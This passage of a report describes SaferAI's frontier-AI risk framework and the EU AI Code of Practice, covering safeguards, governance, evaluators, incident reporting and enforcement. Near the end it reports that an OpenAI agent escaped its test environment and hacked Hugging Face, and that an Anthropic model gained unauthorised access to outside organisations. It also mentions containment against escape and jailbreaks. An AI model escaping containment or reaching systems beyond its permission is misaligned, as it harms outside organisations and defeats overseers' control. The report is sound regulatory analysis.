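He was more hopeful about the Code's requirement that methods be state of the art. He thought that if researchers developed a better way to estimate risk, the AI Office could be asking companies to use it within eight to twelve months. He said this was most likely in risk modelling and risk estimation. SaferAI works on both, so it has a stake in that prediction. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed unsolved problems for each part of the process.

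## Safeguards, internal governance and outside checks

If a model's estimated risk is too high, its developer has to reduce that risk before going further. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, SaferAI described how to do this, who in the company should make such decisions, and who should check them. The final Code covers the same topics, but it mostly states what safeguards must achieve and lets each signatory choose its own.

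### Safeguards

SaferAI sorts safeguards into three kinds and wants developers to measure how well each works. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Others guard against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

| Kind | Purpose | Examples | Possible measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | Control access to the model, and keep an autonomous model from escaping | Isolated storage of weights, strict limits on which software can run, programmes against insider threats | A security level, confirmed by outside auditors |
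| Deployment | Limit misuse and accidents | Filters on inputs and outputs, safety training, checks on customers | Jailbroken interactions per month |
| Assurance | Give positive evidence that a dangerous model will not cause harm | Detecting deception from a model's internal workings, mathematical proofs about its behaviour | Share of the model's components that researchers can reverse-engineer |

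Developers can argue that a weak model is safe because it fails tests of dangerous abilities. Once a model passes those tests, the argument no longer works, and SaferAI wants evidence that the model won't use the abilities to do harm. It acknowledged in early 2025 that nobody had shown a method that could provide strong evidence of this for large language models. Developers should therefore have a credible plan for developing such a method and state the assumptions behind it. But a plan does not reduce risk by itself, and under SaferAI's rule a developer whose safeguards fall short must stop.

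On containment, the final Code requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security must withstand. SaferAI's Papadatos explained in AI Frontiers that these include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Campos considered this goal equivalent to level three on a common scale for protecting model weights, although the Code doesn't name that level.

Insiders are especially hard to defend against because a company has to assume that any employee might be compromised. According to Campos, Anthropic dropped insider threats from its own version of the standard ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk. Campos thought this was partly true, but suspected that the company also wasn't ready. He doubted that companies would meet the Code's security goal by mid-2026.

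The Code is looser on deployment. It lists many possible safeguards but requires none of them, so a signatory has to show that the ones it chose are enough. Campos wanted companies to make predictions that others could check, such as fewer than one successful jailbreak a month.

### Responsibility inside the company

SaferAI proposes separating the people who take risks from those who check them. A senior manager owns each risk and decides what to do about it. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process and challenges the managers' decisions, but owns none of the risks. Unlike a manager with a release date to meet, the risk officer should have no reason to play down a bad test result.

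A committee of the board oversees senior management and takes a longer-term view. Internal auditors can investigate any part of the company and report to the board's audit committee rather than to the managers they are examining. SaferAI also wants outside auditors, because internal ones may lack technical expertise. All employees can see a risk register, which lists who is responsible for each risk, how large it is before and after safeguards, and what the company plans to do next.

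The final Code has close equivalents for most of these roles. As Campos described it, an executive must be responsible for each risk, a committee must oversee risk, someone must run and monitor the process, and internal auditors must be free to criticise it. This part of the Code surprised him most because it went furthest beyond what companies were doing. OpenAI's safety policy already included a fair amount of it, but few other companies' policies did. Banks and airlines have used versions of this arrangement for years.

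SaferAI also wants employees to be able to report problems anonymously and without retaliation. All three drafts of the Code included protection for whistleblowers, but the final text dropped it, which Campos called one of the Code's biggest failures. He guessed that a large company had pushed for the cut, but said he wasn't sure. The EU has a separate whistleblower law, but he did not think people should count on it here. The final text kept the provisions on safety culture in a much weaker form, and he found it hard to see how the AI Office could enforce them.

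### Outside evaluators and the Model Report

SaferAI wants independent experts to review a company's testing methods and run their own tests, with enough access and resources for both. It also wants the company to promise not to interfere with their findings or suppress them. This was a fairly mainstream view when the drafting began. In a 2024 survey, 76 experts assessed 27 ways to reduce systemic risks and stressed outside scrutiny, early evaluation and transparency. They were giving their opinion of what would work, before anyone had tried most of the measures under a binding law.

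The final Code requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the company's own staff. AI Frontiers presented this as an answer to the old complaint that AI companies evaluate their own models.

Evaluators still depend on the companies for access. Campos said that a company can stop working with an evaluator who is too critical, so evaluators ask for little and soften what they say. The Code helps somewhat by providing for their reports to go in the Model Report, the document on a model's risks and safeguards that a signatory gives the AI Office. Regulators could then read the evaluators' views unfiltered, even if the public could not.

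Companies were already publishing similar documents, called system cards, but not always on time. Campos noted that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, and that OpenAI's o3 model was in use inside another product before its card appeared. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had finished testing before release.

A signatory must also state in its Model Report how the model is supposed to behave. Campos valued this because a company that states the intended behaviour in advance can't later explain away a departure from it. The signatory must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and explain why its safeguards meet their goals. It must supply a small random sample of inputs and outputs from its tests, so that the AI Office can look for obvious flaws without requiring the whole test set.

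An audience member asked Campos how the Office would know that the sample was random. Campos conceded that it couldn't know for certain, but said that large companies break the law less often than people expect and that a company that cheated systematically would probably be caught eventually.

The Code reduces this work for smaller models. If a company trains three models of different sizes, shows that the most capable one is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for those two.

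### Serious incidents

Because AI risks change quickly and errors can stay hidden, SaferAI wants developers to report incidents to regulators or industry bodies. Under the final Code, signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and theft of a model's weights. The first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on severity, and the signatory must send updates until it has resolved the incident.

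Campos based his case for incident reporting on aviation. Engineers concentrated on mechanical failures until accident reports showed that human error was causing most crashes. He hoped incident reports would correct AI developers' assumptions in the same way.

Campos also wanted companies to say what they had done about each incident. In 2023, AI companies had promised the White House that they would accept reports of vulnerabilities, and they set up email addresses for them. When someone later tested the addresses, some companies replied, but almost none fixed the problem. Campos said this happened because safety work loses out to other work, not because companies were hostile, and that regulation makes it a higher priority.

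### Why the Code sets goals

Campos praised the Code for prescribing what companies must achieve rather than what they must do, and for nesting its commitments. The top commitment is to keep risk at an acceptable level, and the more detailed ones serve it. A company that follows the wording of a detailed measure but defeats its purpose has therefore still broken the commitment above it.

The second draft included numerical targets, or key performance indicators, which made it more prescriptive. The chairs dropped them in the third draft and did not expect to bring them back in the final text, according to the European Commission.

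Companies could easily have met such targets without becoming safer. For example, a company with 20 evaluations, 10 of them highly valid, would be at 50%, short of the 75% target for highly valid evaluations. It could reach 75% (30 out of 40) by adding 20 simple tests whose validity was easy to show, but it would know no more about the dangers that are hard to test.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, told the AI Office in its response to the 2024 consultation that overly rigid transparency rules could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. It preferred model cards, short documents describing a model, which many developers already published. The final Code partly addresses this concern, since the full Model Report goes to the AI Office and the public gets only a summary.

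SaferAI's support for flexibility has limits. The thresholds in its own framework apply to results, such as how often a jailbreak succeeds, whereas the second draft's validity target applied to the quality of a company's procedures. SaferAI could therefore welcome the end of those targets and still, without contradiction, want companies to commit to numerical thresholds for their safeguards.

Goals are also harder to enforce than prescribed measures. An inspector needs more expertise and time to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough than to count its evaluations. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

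The burden on companies was probably smaller than some critics feared. Stelling and colleagues searched the safety policies, model cards and similar public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the third draft's sixteen safety and security commitments. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

That is good evidence that the drafters did not invent the requirements from nothing. It is weaker evidence that any company was close to complying, since the five companies could differ from one measure to the next. A relevant passage might also fall well short of the measure, or describe something the company had promised but not done. The researchers said they were not assessing legal compliance.

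### SaferAI's verdict

Papadatos, who had given feedback on the Code during its drafting, called it "a massive step in the right direction" in AI Frontiers. He gave most weight to risk modelling, outside evaluation and public summaries. He also listed several weaknesses.

The most serious gap was that the AI Act applies only to models placed on the EU market, so the Code does not cover a model that a company uses solely for its own research. This matters for loss of control because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. SaferAI's framework therefore calls for monitoring and safeguards during training.

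Papadatos also thought companies kept too much freedom to decide what risk was acceptable, though he accepted that regulators could not yet set thresholds for every risk. He was unsure whether fines would deter companies that already spent far more than they earned. Enforcement would depend on political will, and the pressure against it was considerable. The US government had objected to the Code, and 46 chief executives had asked for a two-year pause in the rules.

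Campos called the Code "a major success" but expected it to do more for the best companies than for the worst. Companies with weak practices would do the minimum, and he doubted that the EU alone could force them to do much more. Careful companies, though, could adopt better methods as researchers developed them. Company representatives had told him that they gave the Code much higher priority than earlier voluntary pledges.

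### Signatories and enforcement

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code by 30 July 2025, according to the project page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta refused to sign. In August, Campos also counted Amazon and xAI among the signatories. He expected Meta to look for easy interpretations of the law, such as a notice on its download page against deploying the model in the EU, and the AI Office to reject them.

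For the first year the AI Office could not enforce the rules. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them by article:

- demand documents and information (Article 91);
- evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92);
- order a company to correct a problem (Article 93);
- impose fines (Article 101).

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before their release.

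The Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at the same time. This partly makes up for what the final Code had lost, but a channel does not by itself protect whistleblowers from being fired.

The Office first used the powers on 24 August, when it sent model providers formal requests for information. Providers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, the Office's approach had been very cooperative before August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*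 (2026).

By then the Office had a real case to deal with. In July, an OpenAI agent had broken out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, but Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

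In October it emerged that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about such incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, the central question in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is close to the gap Papadatos pointed out fifteen months earlier. If the Act doesn't apply, a company could follow the Code for every model it sells and still have no duty under the Act to contain the models it is testing.

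Campos forecast in August 2025 that the Code would have visible effects by mid-2026, with companies having to fulfil roughly 75% of its commitments by then. Outsiders can't check the percentage, because the full Model Reports go only to the AI Office. Twelve providers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but companies had begun publishing them before the Code existed, so the number doesn't show that the Code changed anything.

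The timing also counts against the forecast. The Office could not fine companies until August 2026, and in the autumn it was still asking two of the leading signatories for basic information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Campos correctly expected enforcement to be gradual. He also thought the Office might fine Meta 3 or 4% of its global revenue within a year to eighteen months if it held out, a period that ends in February 2027. The enforcement steps reported by early December 2026 were requests for information.
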